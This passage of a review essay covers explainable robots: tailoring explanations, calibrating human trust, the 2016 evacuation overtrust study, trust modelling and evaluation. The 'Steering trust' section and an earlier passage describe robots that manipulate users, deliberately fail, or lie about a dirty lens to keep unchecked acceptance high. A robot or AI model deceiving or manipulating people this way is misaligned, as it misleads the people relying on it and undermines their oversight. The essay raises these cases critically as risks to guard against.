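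Their dialogue model describes how this negotiation could go. Before anything surprising happens, the robot says what it is for and what it can and can't do. It treats a new user as a novice and updates its picture of them as they talk. When the user later asks about something unexpected, the robot explains it in words or pictures and makes clear whether it was intentional or a malfunction. The user can then ask follow-up questions, or move to a related topic and return. In an examination phase, the user can test the explanation for inconsistencies, and the robot can check whether the user has understood it, perhaps by offering several versions and asking which is right. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how well they understand explanations, so a user's saying they understand isn't good evidence that they do. But too much checking would annoy people, so Papagni and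 Koeszegi would let the user decide how much to accept.

A plausible explanation can still rest on false premises. Papagni and Koeszegi describe a care robot that advises an older person to rest because its sensors have picked up a raised heart rate and heavy breathing. If the pulse sensor had slipped and given a false reading, the robot would give the same plausible explanation. Papagni and Koeszegi acknowledge this risk and offer the examination phase as their answer.

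Questioning helps when the user can check the robot's answers independently. A nurse who asks "What was the reading?" can take the pulse by hand, but the person in the chair may feel fine and have no way to tell whether the robot is wrong. Follow-up questions may not expose an error either, because a language model can answer ten of them consistently from the same false reading. Even specialists may not probe. Papagni and Koeszegi cite a study in which expert practitioners relied too much on the visual output of tools for interpreting machine-learning models. An examination phase would therefore work better if the robot had to show its evidence, such as the reading and when it was taken, and explain how the user could check it.

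They describe their work as mainly conceptual and call for experiments to test it. They ran one study of explanations, with a virtual learning assistant, but it concerned trust and didn't test whether questioning exposes a false premise.

A robot can reasonably use plausibility to choose among true statements, because a complete log of its computation would be accurate but useless to most listeners. Model reconciliation looks for corrections that make the robot's plan seem right to the listener, but it allows only corrections that match the robot's own model. In conversation, a robot could similarly negotiate how much to say and in what form, while taking every statement from its records.

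### Fitting explanations to one person

A nurse and a resident may need different explanations of the same detour, and so may two residents. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes customisation, in which users choose settings such as the robot's voice, from personalisation, in which the robot learns about an individual and adapts its behaviour to them. To personalise, the robot builds a user model from stable characteristics such as language, behaviour such as gaze and speech, task performance, and direct feedback. For explanations, the model would have to cover at least what the person already knows, whether they can see a screen or hear speech, how much detail they can follow, and whether they want an explanation at that moment.

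Most of this is uncertain, especially when the robot first meets someone. Andriella and colleagues warn that a system with little information about a person tends to rely on stereotypes. A robot that has just met an 85-year-old retired engineer might assume poor hearing and a poor memory, and give one slow sentence of explanation when the engineer wanted the fault code. If the engineer politely accepts this, the robot may take it as confirmation that its assumptions were right.

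Foundation models can talk to almost anyone about almost anything, so they seem to help with the shortage of data. But Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026) argue in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability* that they create new problems. One is that they often default to generic explanations, which sound fluent but reflect neither the listener's background nor the system's limits.

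They also argue that such models can misread disabled and neurodivergent people, because the models learned mostly from the behaviour of people who are neither. An autistic person may look away while listening with interest. A robot that mistakes this for discomfort might back away and say, "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable." The explanation may well be faithful, since the estimate of discomfort could have caused the movement. It is also plausible to anyone else in the room, but the robot has still told everyone present something false about the person. Doğan and colleagues say that such explanations strengthen the bias while making it harder to notice.

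Manipulation is a further risk. A robot that has learned which reasons a person finds convincing can give those reasons even if they did not influence its decision. To get someone to continue an exercise, it might mention their grandchildren because that worked last time. Doğan and colleagues add that a tailored explanation can make a robot seem more competent than it is. Andriella and colleagues expect a physical body to increase the danger, and cite studies in which robots were more persuasive than computers. The evidence on trust is mixed, since other studies they cite found no difference between a robot and its virtual counterpart.

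These arguments concern what could happen, and they are supported by research on biased language models and on how people respond to robots. Neither paper measures how often a robot misreads a disabled user in this way or manipulates someone through its explanations. The mechanism behind the misreading is credible enough that a manufacturer should check for it before selling a robot to disabled users.

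Doğan and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Robots should choose words, pictures or gestures to suit the person. A child with a language disorder might get short sentences and pictures, which would be no use to somebody who is blind.
- Users should help to design the explanations, including how the robot adapts them and how it tells people that it has done so.
- Developers should adapt a robot to groups of similar users first, and to individuals as more data becomes available.
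- They should use smaller, carefully chosen datasets that represent people whom the large ones neglect.

They also want robots to admit uncertainty, to claim no more than the system can justify, and to give explanations only when these are likely to help.

Doğan and colleagues illustrate the recommendations with an imagined robot for schools, care homes and clinics, but report no experiment. Researchers have tried some of the ideas separately. Wachowiak and colleagues mention a study in which nurses in a geriatric unit helped design a robot's explanations, and a system in which a language model builds a profile of the user from past conversations. To support using small datasets, Doğan and colleagues cite work on fairness in mental wellbeing coaching, which is only loosely related to explaining a robot's actions. The best-supported suggestion is probably to explain less when a task is simple.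 Doğan and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made little difference in simple tasks but improved performance in complex ones.

The recommendation to start from groups of similar users is hard to reconcile with the warning about stereotypes, because the robot has to assign a person to a group before it knows much about them. Asking the person would avoid some of the guesswork, but Andriella and colleagues point out that settings take effort and put people with less time, confidence or technical skill at a disadvantage, so a caregiver might have to help. A robot could also ask a question when its inference is uncertain. "Would you like me to move back?" lets the autistic listener say no, without the robot having to tell everyone in the room how they feel.

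## How explanations change trust, and whether robots can measure it

An explanation can suit its listener and still leave them trusting the robot too much or too little. In 2020, Setchi and colleagues made trust the second of their research challenges. They called for models of situational and learned trust and for ways to sense trust in real time, and asked whether trust could serve as a control variable.

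### What calibrated trust means

Researchers who study automation commonly divide trust into three kinds. Dispositional trust is a general readiness to trust machines, which varies with personality, age and culture. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task's risk, and learned trust comes from experience with the robot. Setchi and colleagues left out dispositional trust, which a robot can do little to change, but it matters a good deal at a first meeting. Papagni and Koeszegi add that newcomers also judge a robot by the companies, experts and regulators behind it. Initial trust can therefore be very high or very low regardless of what the robot can do.

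Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behavior. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) separates both from trustworthiness, which is a property of the machine, and notes that the trust people report can differ from the trust they show. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), too much trust can lead people to misuse a technology, and too little can lead them to stop using it. If a robot steadies people as they stand up, a resident who overtrusts it may lean on it when it isn't ready. A resident who distrusts it may get up alone and fall, and only this resident would benefit from trusting it more.

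People's trust in a robot should match how well it performs in each situation, not just its average performance. Suppose a care robot brings the right medicine box 98% of the time in daylight and 70% of the time under lamps. Someone who trusts it at the average of 84% all day will check too much in daylight and too little under lamps. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) therefore recommends calibrating trust both in the robot as a whole and in each of its functions. An explanation helps if it makes clear which situation the listener is in.

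### Following a robot that has just got lost

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead volunteers to a conference room, which it did badly for half of the 26 people in the main experiment. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot". In the bad runs, the researcher steered it into the wrong room and twice around in a circle. While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signed doorway they had come in by, and all 26 followed it.

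In smaller tests, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter told the volunteers that it had broken down, but they also still followed it in the emergency. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most did not leave the way they had come in.

Only about 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot get lost. With so few, there could have been no refusals even if the true refusal rate were as high as one in five. Most volunteers were students on a university campus, who may have assumed nobody there would put them in danger. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Members of the same group later wrote in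 *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) that many factors remained unexplored, and that they were moving to virtual reality because physical experiments of this kind are so demanding.

The robot gave no explanations, so the experiment can't show whether one would have helped. The closest thing to an explanation was the experimenter's remark about the breakdown, which had no visible effect. A general warning given minutes earlier may be too weak to compete with smoke, an alarm and a brightly lit pointer. The researchers, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016), concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either always work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". But a robot that points the wrong way because its map is wrong has no malfunction to report.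 *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust as one reason for robots to stop guiding people in evacuations and focus on staying out of their way, which looks like the safer course for now.

### Higher ratings and better decisions

Many experiments on explanation measure trust by asking people to rate it. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) did this with the bottle-opening robot that the Cardiff paper cites. The robot chose each action by combining two models. A symbolic planner had learned which sequences of actions, such as grasping, pushing and twisting, open a bottle. A haptic model used the forces on the gripper to predict what a human demonstrator would do next.

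Each of 150 people, split into five groups, watched one video in which the robot opened a medicine bottle and one in which it failed. One group received no explanation. The other four received a live display of the planner's steps, a display of the forces on the gripper, both displays, or a short summary to read at the end. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot to open a medicine bottle. The average was 71.7 without an explanation, 81.9 with the planner display and 82.6 with both displays. It was 75.7 with the forces alone, a rise too small to be statistically significant.

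The written summary scored 70.1, slightly below giving no explanation. Setchi and colleagues quote one such summary, a sentence about pushing and twisting the cap, but the rise in trust they report came from the moving displays. The summary did help people predict the robot's next action, so an explanation can be informative without raising trust.

All five groups had seen the robot succeed once and fail once, so they had the same direct evidence of how often it succeeds, but the planner display still raised trust by ten points. Edmonds and colleagues did not compare the ratings with the robot's success rate, so the increase could reflect better calibration or overtrust. The haptic model did better than the planner on the bottle with the most difficult lock, yet showing people the forces hardly affected their ratings. A manufacturer that chose explanations by their trust scores would display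 the planner and leave out the forces, which mattered most for that bottle.

An experiment that tests calibration needs a robot that people should sometimes disobey. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) built one in simulation for *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*. Participants searched eight buildings in each of three missions, and a scout robot told them whether each building was safe. They could put on protective gear, which took time, or go in without it, which was fatal if the building was dangerous. One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen.

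Some participants heard only the robot's assessment. Others also heard how confident it was ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had each detected. The table gives the averages for the 140 people in the analysis.

| Robot and explanation | Reported trust (1–7) | Followed its advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, none | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% |
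| Faulty, confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% |
| Faulty, observations | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% |
| Perfect, none | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Perfect, confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Perfect, observations | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% |

The faulty robot was wrong about one time in six, so a person who always obeyed it would have been right roughly 83% of the time. Without explanations, people did worse than that because they also rejected good advice. With explanations, they beat 83%, so they were rejecting at least some of the bad advice. Mission success rose from 52% to over 90%. These results are good evidence that explanations can help people calibrate their reliance on a robot.

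People who heard confidence levels reported trusting the faulty robot about as much as the perfect one (6.15 against 6.18). Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations had made the faulty robot more useful. This seems fair, since a robot that tells people when to doubt it deserves more trust than one that doesn't. Taken alone, though, the ratings look like overtrust. Across all participants, reported trust and compliance correlated at only 0.43, so each accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other.

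People obeyed the perfect robot slightly less when it gave confidence levels. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but "78% confident" may put people off correct advice. The method also depended on the kind of fault. Only the camera was broken, so the other sensors sometimes contradicted it, and the robot's confidence fell when it was wrong. If one cause had misled all the sensors, the robot would have reported high confidence in a wrong answer, and its explanation would have encouraged people to walk in.

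Wang and colleagues contrast their explanations with those in an earlier study by Mary Dzindolet and others, who told people beforehand why an automated aid might make mistakes. Those explanations also raised trust, but they worked more or less as an excuse, because they gave people no way to tell which advice was bad.

An explanation can also change how people see a robot without affecting their view of its skill. In *Explain yourself!*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) showed 92 people videos of two simulated NICO robots playing a difficult version of noughts and crosses. Both robots used the same learned policy, but one also justified its moves. A separate set of 12 rules produced these justifications after the policy had chosen, so the reasons given were not the ones that had produced the moves. People rightly did not rate the explaining robot as more competent or intelligent, but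 they found it more lively and human-like.

### After an error or a refusal

Papagni and Koeszegi expected explanations to matter most at the first meeting and after something unexpected. They and their colleagues tested both ideas with a virtual learning assistant instead of a robot. *Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024) reports the full results. In seven sessions, 171 people received recommendations on what to study for a quiz. For 82 of them, the fourth recommendation was faulty. Some of the 82 could read from the start how the system worked, and then received an explanation that one of its algorithms was inaccurate. The others never received an explanation.

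| Group with the faulty recommendation | Trust before the error | At the error | One session later |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Without explanations | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

The explanations at the start did not raise initial trust, and the explanation of the error did not reduce the drop in trust. But it sped up the recovery, which was complete after one more session, while the other group had regained less than half of the trust it lost. Papagni and Koeszegi report that the difference in recovery was statistically significant, although the margins of error around the last two scores overlap. The effect was strongest among people who dislike risk. There was also a trend for explanations to make the system seem more trustworthy even when people didn't open them.

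A firefighting game produced the same pattern with a simulated robot. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people searched a burning building with a robot. The robot refused one request for help because it was leading somebody else out. Half of the players saw the message "I'm busy", and the others saw the real reason. On a 10-point scale, average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 without the reason and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 6.21 without the reason and 7.89 with it.

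In this case the recovery also made trust better calibrated, because the robot had been right to refuse. But on a longer questionnaire, trust fell almost as much in the group given a reason (5.79 points) as in the group given none (6.35 points). Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the fall in the group given no reason was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two falls differed. The players also had to use the robot for some fires, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they trusted it.

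*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises experiments in which apologies, explanations and promises became less effective as violations accumulated, and in which a broken promise lowered trust more than simpler repairs did. This is reassuring for calibration, since a robot that keeps failing shouldn't be able to regain trust just by talking.

### Trust as a running count

A simple model shows what an explanation has to change. It treats trust as the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed next time, and represents the estimate by a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an uncertain probability. The distribution has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which work like counts of successes and failures. Its mean is

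$\text{trust} = \dfrac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$

Each success adds 1 to $\alpha$ and each failure adds 1 to $\beta$. The starting values reflect dispositional trust and whatever the person has heard beforehand.

Suppose a nurse starts with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$ for a delivery robot, so trust is 0.75. After six correct deliveries, $\alpha$ is 9 and trust is 0.90. The robot then takes a parcel to the wrong room, so $\beta$ becomes 2 and trust falls to $9/11 \approx 0.82$. The robot needs nine more correct deliveries to bring trust back to 0.90.

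With $n = \alpha + \beta$, a success raises trust by $\beta / n(n+1)$ and a failure lowers it by $\alpha / n(n+1)$. A failure therefore lowers trust $\alpha/\beta$ times as much as a success raises it, or nine times as much when trust is 0.90. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that puts the ratio at about 1.5, but the simple model gives that figure only when trust is 0.60. Modellers can weight failures and successes differently, but an average ratio from many studies may still be a poor guide to one person who already trusts a robot a great deal.

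*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) tested explanations of different lengths. In a short one, the robot said it had mixed up the room numbers. In a longer one, it said that a smudge on its cameras had confused it, and that a staff member had cleaned the lens, so it wouldn't happen again. In the model, the short explanation changes little, because a mix-up could easily recur. The longer one gives the nurse a reason to count the failed parcel delivery as less than a whole failure. If she counts it as a quarter of a failure, $\beta$ is 1.25 and trust is $9/10.25 \approx 0.88$.

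This is only justified if somebody cleaned the lens. If it is still dirty, the robot should say so, and the nurse can start a separate count for deliveries with a dirty lens. That count starts from the same 3 and 1 and already includes one failure, which gives $3/5 = 0.60$, while her trust in the robot with a clean lens stays at 0.90. Explanations like the scout robot's similarly let people trust one piece of advice more than another. To affect trust, an explanation at the first meeting would have to change the starting values, and in the learning-assistant study it apparently didn't.

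People differ from the model in several ways. In Webb and colleagues' study, players' trust fell by nearly four points after a single refusal and recovered most of that loss within minutes. A simple count of successes would not predict this. The players may have been judging the robot's intentions as well as its ability. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), people's decisions to delegate tasks depended on their views of both.

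The model also responds too slowly to failures after long use. After 96 successes the nurse's trust is $99/100 = 0.99$. If the gripper wears out and the robot drops three trays in a row, trust falls only to $99/103 \approx 0.96$. Modellers can fix this by gradually giving old evidence less weight. But *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that people's confidence can also grow through uneventful use while the hardware wears, and that single-session studies can't detect this. The fire, bottle-video, scout-robot and firefighting-game studies all had only one session.

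### Reading trust from behaviour and the body

To adapt its explanations to a person's trust, a robot has to estimate that trust without constantly asking. By 2016, before the Cardiff paper appeared, Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek had published OPTIMo, a program that inferred trust during a task. According to Wang and colleagues, Xu and Dudek used the moments when a supervisor took control from the robot or handed it back. Researchers have since tried many other signals. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) draws on studies of body movement, facial features and distance from the robot.

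*PPTP* (2025) describes a classifier that sorts a person's trust into levels using heart activity, skin conductance, muscle activity and a measure of how well the person and the robot are working together on a construction task. Its accuracy was over 80% with three levels and 74.3% with seven. Resting heart rate and skin conductance vary a lot from person to person, so for a robot that meets a new resident, the relevant accuracy is on people whose signals were not in the training data. The paper's conclusion does not report this separately. A system that has to learn each user's signals first would need many trust ratings from them, which could be hard to collect from someone with dementia.

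Overtrust means that trust stays high although performance is poor. A classifier that relies heavily on performance will tend to report low trust in those cases, and so miss the overtrust that a care robot most needs to detect.

Even a fairly accurate detector of overtrust would raise many false alarms. Suppose people overtrust a robot on 10 out of 100 occasions, and the detector is right 80% of the time both when they overtrust it and when they don't. It would catch 8 of the 10 cases but also flag 18 of the other 90, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be correct.

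Behaviour is an ambiguous sign of trust. Someone who keeps watching the gripper may distrust it, find it interesting, or be waiting to take the cup. Someone who stands well back may be afraid, or may need room for a walking frame. Taking over from the robot is a clearer sign of distrust, but a busy caregiver may do it to save time. A raised heart rate means little during the rehabilitation exercises that Setchi and colleagues had in mind. They also suggested measuring willingness to cooperate, but a resident who can't reach the stop button, or doesn't want to be a nuisance, will seem to cooperate.

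*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* favours evidence from behaviour over evidence from attitudes, and the scout-robot results support this because participants' decisions revealed more than their ratings. But those participants were free to disobey, and the experimenters knew which advice was wrong. A robot in a home usually cannot tell whether the person had a real choice or whether its own advice was right. Since 2020, researchers have become better at classifying trust in the laboratory, but they are still far from a sensor that a care robot could safely act on.

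### Steering trust

Suppose the sensing worked. A planner could then include trust in its description of the situation, alongside the positions of objects and people. Let $s$ be the state of the world, $\theta$ the person's trust, $a$ the robot's action (which may be an explanation) and $u$ what the person does in response. The planner needs two predictions:

$p(u \mid \theta, s, a) \quad\text{and}\quad p(\theta' \mid \theta, s, a, u)$

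The first is how the person will respond at a given level of trust, and the second is how their trust will then change. Since the robot can't observe $\theta$ directly, it keeps a probability for each possible level and updates these whenever the person acts. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward

$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t, u_t)\right]$

Min Chen, Harold Soh and colleagues published a planner of this type in 2020, in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their robot cleared a table with a person who could step in at any time. It learned to move low-risk objects first, to build trust before it reached for fragile ones. It sometimes failed on purpose when it predicted that the person trusted it too much. So, to answer the question in the Cardiff paper, trust can serve as a control variable, at least in a small task, but this doesn't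 settle whether it should.

The objection is that the same planner will manipulate people if its reward favours that. Suppose the delivery robot is right 60% of the time when its lens is dirty. The nurse's trust is 0.88 if the robot tells her the lens is clean and 0.60 if it tells her the lens is dirty. A planner rewarded for the number of deliveries she accepts without checking will lie and tell her the lens is clean.

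Such a planner could use several existing findings about trust. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which the explanations that best repaired trust blamed something outside the robot. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that in other experiments, apologies worked better when the robot took the blame, so the planner would learn which approach works on which listener. And if people trust a system more simply because explanations are available, the planner could gain trust by offering explanations that nobody reads.

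One proposed safeguard is to steer trust only towards measured reliability. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that does the necessary comparison while a system is running, although for AI systems in general rather than robots in particular. It estimates the person's trust, $\mathcal{H}_t$, and the machine's trustworthiness, $\mathcal{M}_t$, and calculates

$\Delta_t = \mathcal{H}_t - \mathcal{M}_t$

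If $\Delta_t$ is above a threshold $\tau$, the person is overtrusting the system, and if it is below $-\tau$, they are undertrusting it. In either case the testbed shows the person a warning and sends a prompt to the language model. Designers can set a lower threshold where the risk is higher. With the dirty lens, the lie gives a gap of $0.88 - 0.60 = 0.28$ and the truth gives none, so a planner that minimised the gap would choose the truth.

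But minimising the gap between trust and reliability doesn't guarantee honesty. Suppose the nurse's trust is 0.90 after nine counted successes and one failure, and the robot's measured reliability is 0.80. A deliberate wrong delivery would lower her trust to 0.82 and almost close the gap, and so would a false story about a fault. Designers therefore need separate rules that forbid false statements and deliberate failures, even when these would improve calibration. To reduce overtrust honestly, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* suggests revealing the conditions under which the robot may fail. To reduce undertrust, it suggests demonstrating what the robot can do. It also proposes structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. This may work better than describing the limits, given how little the learning assistant's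 initial explanations achieved.

The safeguard also depends on the quality of $\mathcal{M}_t$, which should come from recorded outcomes that somebody has checked, because a robot's own confidence can be high when it is wrong. There may be few checked outcomes for any one task. If a robot has delivered 27 of 30 trays correctly, its true success rate could be from about 74% to 97%. $\mathcal{H}_t$ has errors too, and a threshold wide enough to allow for both sources of error would miss a good deal of overtrust.

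A care robot can do without $\mathcal{H}_t$ if it reports its reliability to everyone. The scout robot improved people's decisions this way without estimating how much they trusted it. The delivery robot could tell the nurse, "My lens is dirty, and I get about four in ten deliveries wrong when it is. Please check the label."

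## How explaining robots are tested

Researchers would have to test whether the warning about the dirty lens helps the nurse, and the result would depend on what they measured. The common measures are the explanation's faithfulness, the listener's understanding and satisfaction, and how well the person and the robot then do the task together.

### Four measures that can disagree

Suppose a delivery robot stops outside a lift because its software mistakes a smear on its laser scanner for an obstacle. A carer asks why it has stopped. The table shows how well four possible answers would probably do.

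| Answer | Faithful? | Does the carer understand? | Does the robot get moving? | Is the carer satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Obstacle in cell 212, 87 of the local cost map." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "I'm waiting for the lift." | No | No, but thinks so | No | Yes, at first |
| "Please wipe the scanner on my front." | Gives no reason | A little | Yes | Probably |
| "My scanner reports an obstacle. If you can't see one, please wipe the scanner." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

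Each measure calls for a different experiment. An engineer can check faithfulness without a listener, by wiping the scanner and seeing whether the robot moves off. To test understanding, experimenters often ask people to predict what the robot will do in a new situation, then compare the predictions with what it does. To measure joint performance, they time the task and count errors and successful repairs. Satisfaction is the easiest to measure because it takes only a questionnaire, but people questioned at the lift would give "I'm waiting for the lift" a good score even if it were false.

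Researchers often hope that one benefit of explanations will lead to another. *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that people often expect explanations to improve a team's performance, and calls for rigorous tests of such claims. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports that robots' explanations can fail to improve either understanding or decisions. It also reviews studies of robots that reason about what people believe, and finds none that used the criteria of explainable AI, such as faithfulness.

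### Asking people whether they understand

An experimenter can test people's understanding or ask them to rate it themselves. *Measuring User Understanding in Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Gebelli, Pramanick and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviews how robotics researchers measure understanding. In explainable AI more broadly, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) lists 38 user studies that measured understanding. Sixteen only tested it, nine both tested it and asked people about it, and 13, about a third, relied entirely on what people said they understood.

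That is risky because of the illusion of explanatory depth, a term the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as a zip, and then to write out step by step how the device worked. Many couldn't, and lowered their ratings. People seem to mistake familiarity with a thing, or a rough idea of its purpose, for knowledge of its mechanism.

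A robot that someone sees every day could easily produce the same illusion. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, looked for it in the rehabilitation unit of a care centre for mostly elderly patients. A TIAGo robot patrolled the rooms for five weeks and entered them 7,656 times. It alerted the nursing staff on their phones when it detected someone on the floor, a patient standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open. It also reported its own failures, such as getting lost, and staff could press a button marked "explain me more".

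The 31 participants, nurses and nursing assistants, answered six multiple-choice questions at intervals and rated how sure they were of each answer. One question was how the robot detects a closed door (it assumes the door is closed when it finds no free path into the room). The researchers converted the answers and confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the averages for the 19 people who answered just before and just after an introductory tutorial.

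| Topic of the question | Self-rated, before | Self-rated, after | Tested, before | Tested, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered in the tutorial | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Not covered | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Each question had five options, so guessing would score about 0.20. On topics the tutorial hadn't covered, people's scores stayed close to 0.20, with a small rise that was not statistically significant, but their confidence about those topics more than doubled.

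Using the robot had a similar effect. The more hours staff had spent logged in to the app, the higher they rated their understanding of features they had no chance to learn about (a correlation of 0.30), and the worse they did on the test (−0.40). Gebellí and colleagues suggest that people had formed intuitive but wrong beliefs that the robot's behaviour never corrected. Many participants who were moderately sure of an answer gave "I guess it" as their source.

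The correlations should be read with some caution because they come from 67 questionnaires filled in by at most 31 people, so the data points are not independent. A comparison between people with up to a week's exposure and people with at least a month's showed the same rise in confidence, but it wasn't statistically significant. The test was also short. Only two questions covered what the tutorial had taught, and as printed, both concern the same button in the app. The tutorial result is firmer because it comes from testing the same people about an hour apart.

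If people become more confident simply by spending time around a robot, their ratings of how well they understand it could rise every week even if it explained nothing. A test therefore needs questions with right answers, and enough of them to measure separately how many aspects of the robot a person knows about and how accurate that knowledge is, a distinction made by Gebellí, Ros and colleagues (2024). A carer who knows only that the robot stops for obstacles has an accurate but incomplete mental model. A carer who confidently answers every question may be more worrying, because some of those answers could be wrong.

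### Whether explanations help people help the robot

When a robot gets stuck, the person nearest to it is rarely an engineer. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which explanations help non-engineers work out what has gone wrong. They used a simulated Fetch robot that had to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They combined five objects with six causes of failure to create 30 different failures. Viewers could see the cause of some failures, such as an object that was out of reach or hidden behind something. Other failures came from faults inside the robot and left no visible sign.

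They recruited 80 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone first watched six failures without any explanation, and for each one named the cause and suggested a remedy. Ten people got all of these right and were left out as probable experts. The other 70 then saw 12 more failures, in five groups of 13 to 15. When the object was hidden, the groups received:

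- no explanation;
- the failed action ("Robot could not find the object");
- the failed action and its context (the object is hidden from view);
- the failed action and the last thing the robot had managed to do (scan the objects in front of it);
- all three.

Das and colleagues measured how much each person improved compared with their first six answers. People who were told the context got better at naming causes than people who were told nothing or only the action. They also suggested better remedies than people who were told nothing, though the overall effect of context on remedies only approached significance. Also telling people about the robot's last success helped them name causes, but had no significant overall effect on remedies. The fullest explanation worked best, and it was most useful for faults that nobody could see.

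The results for causes are less impressive than they look. Asking people why the robot failed, when they have just read that the object is hidden from view, tests little more than reading comprehension. Remedies are the better measure because the explanation doesn't contain them, and the effects on remedies were weaker.

In a second experiment, a neural network wrote the explanations from the simulated robot's internal state. It had been trained on kitchen scenes, but the 41 new participants worked on failures in an office. They were split into three groups of 12 to 15, which read the network's explanations, hand-written ones or none. The reported statistics imply that, compared with no explanation, the network's explanations improved people's naming of causes by about 1.6 standard deviations and their remedies by about 0.9. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread.)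 The first effect is very large, and the second fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Das and colleagues conclude that generated explanations work as well as hand-written ones. The groups were so small, though, that the true difference in remedy scores could be as large as about 0.7 standard deviations in either direction. The researchers also trained ten versions of the network and used the one that did best on the same 12 office scenes they then showed participants. Across the ten versions, about 82% of the sentences were exactly right. A hospital would want to know what happens when a sentence is not exactly right, because a person who believes a wrong cause may be worse off than one who has to look for the cause themselves.

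Participants in these experiments didn't have to fix anything, but those in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) helped a robot that was collecting rubbish. Without help, the robot tended to repeat itself, for example by continuing to search for an object without noticing that it had dropped it. It got further with the task when it could recognise a failure and ask for help. This is evidence for asking for help rather than for explaining, but one problem is also relevant to explanation. Progress fell at the harder level, partly because a participant typed instructions to the robot instead of taking over the controls. That might not have happened if the robot had said which kind of help would work.

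### Null results and misplaced credit

Ambsdorf and colleagues found that people saw their explaining robot as livelier than the other robot but no more competent. They also had each person watch three short clips and bet after each one on which robot would win.

| Group | People | Bets on the red robot | Bets on the blue robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither robot explained | 31 | 57 | 36 |
| Red robot explained | 33 | 53 | 46 |
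| Blue robot explained | 28 | 47 | 37 |

Across the two groups that had an explaining robot, 90 of 183 bets (49%) went to that robot. This null result is somewhat reassuring, because the two robots ran the same policy and people had no reason to favour the one that talked more.

The group that received no explanations significantly preferred the red robot, although both robots behaved in the same way. The researchers could not tell whether the colour, the slightly higher voice, the side of the table or the particular moves were responsible. If only the red robot had given explanations and every group had heard them, the researchers could have mistaken a preference for the red robot for an effect of its explanations.

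Experimenters can also mistake the effect of a robot's success for the effect of its explanation. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) measured reliance by having participants watch videos of a robot moving objects and then bet on either the robot or a coin toss, with two dollars of their pay at stake. They judged a robot that failed and then immediately succeeded to be as reliable as one that succeeded without failing. So if a robot drops a cup, explains why and then picks it up, the recovery alone may be why people still rely on it. An experimenter can find out only by including a robot that drops the cup and picks it up without explaining.

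*RFM-HRI* (2026) describes staged failures of a medical robot that fetched items. When asked how the robot should recover, 63.9% of users preferred it to be open about the failure in words, and preferences did not differ significantly between types of failure. This preference is a reason to build robots that tell people about their failures, but it doesn't show that the words help anyone find the missing item.

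### Who takes part, and where

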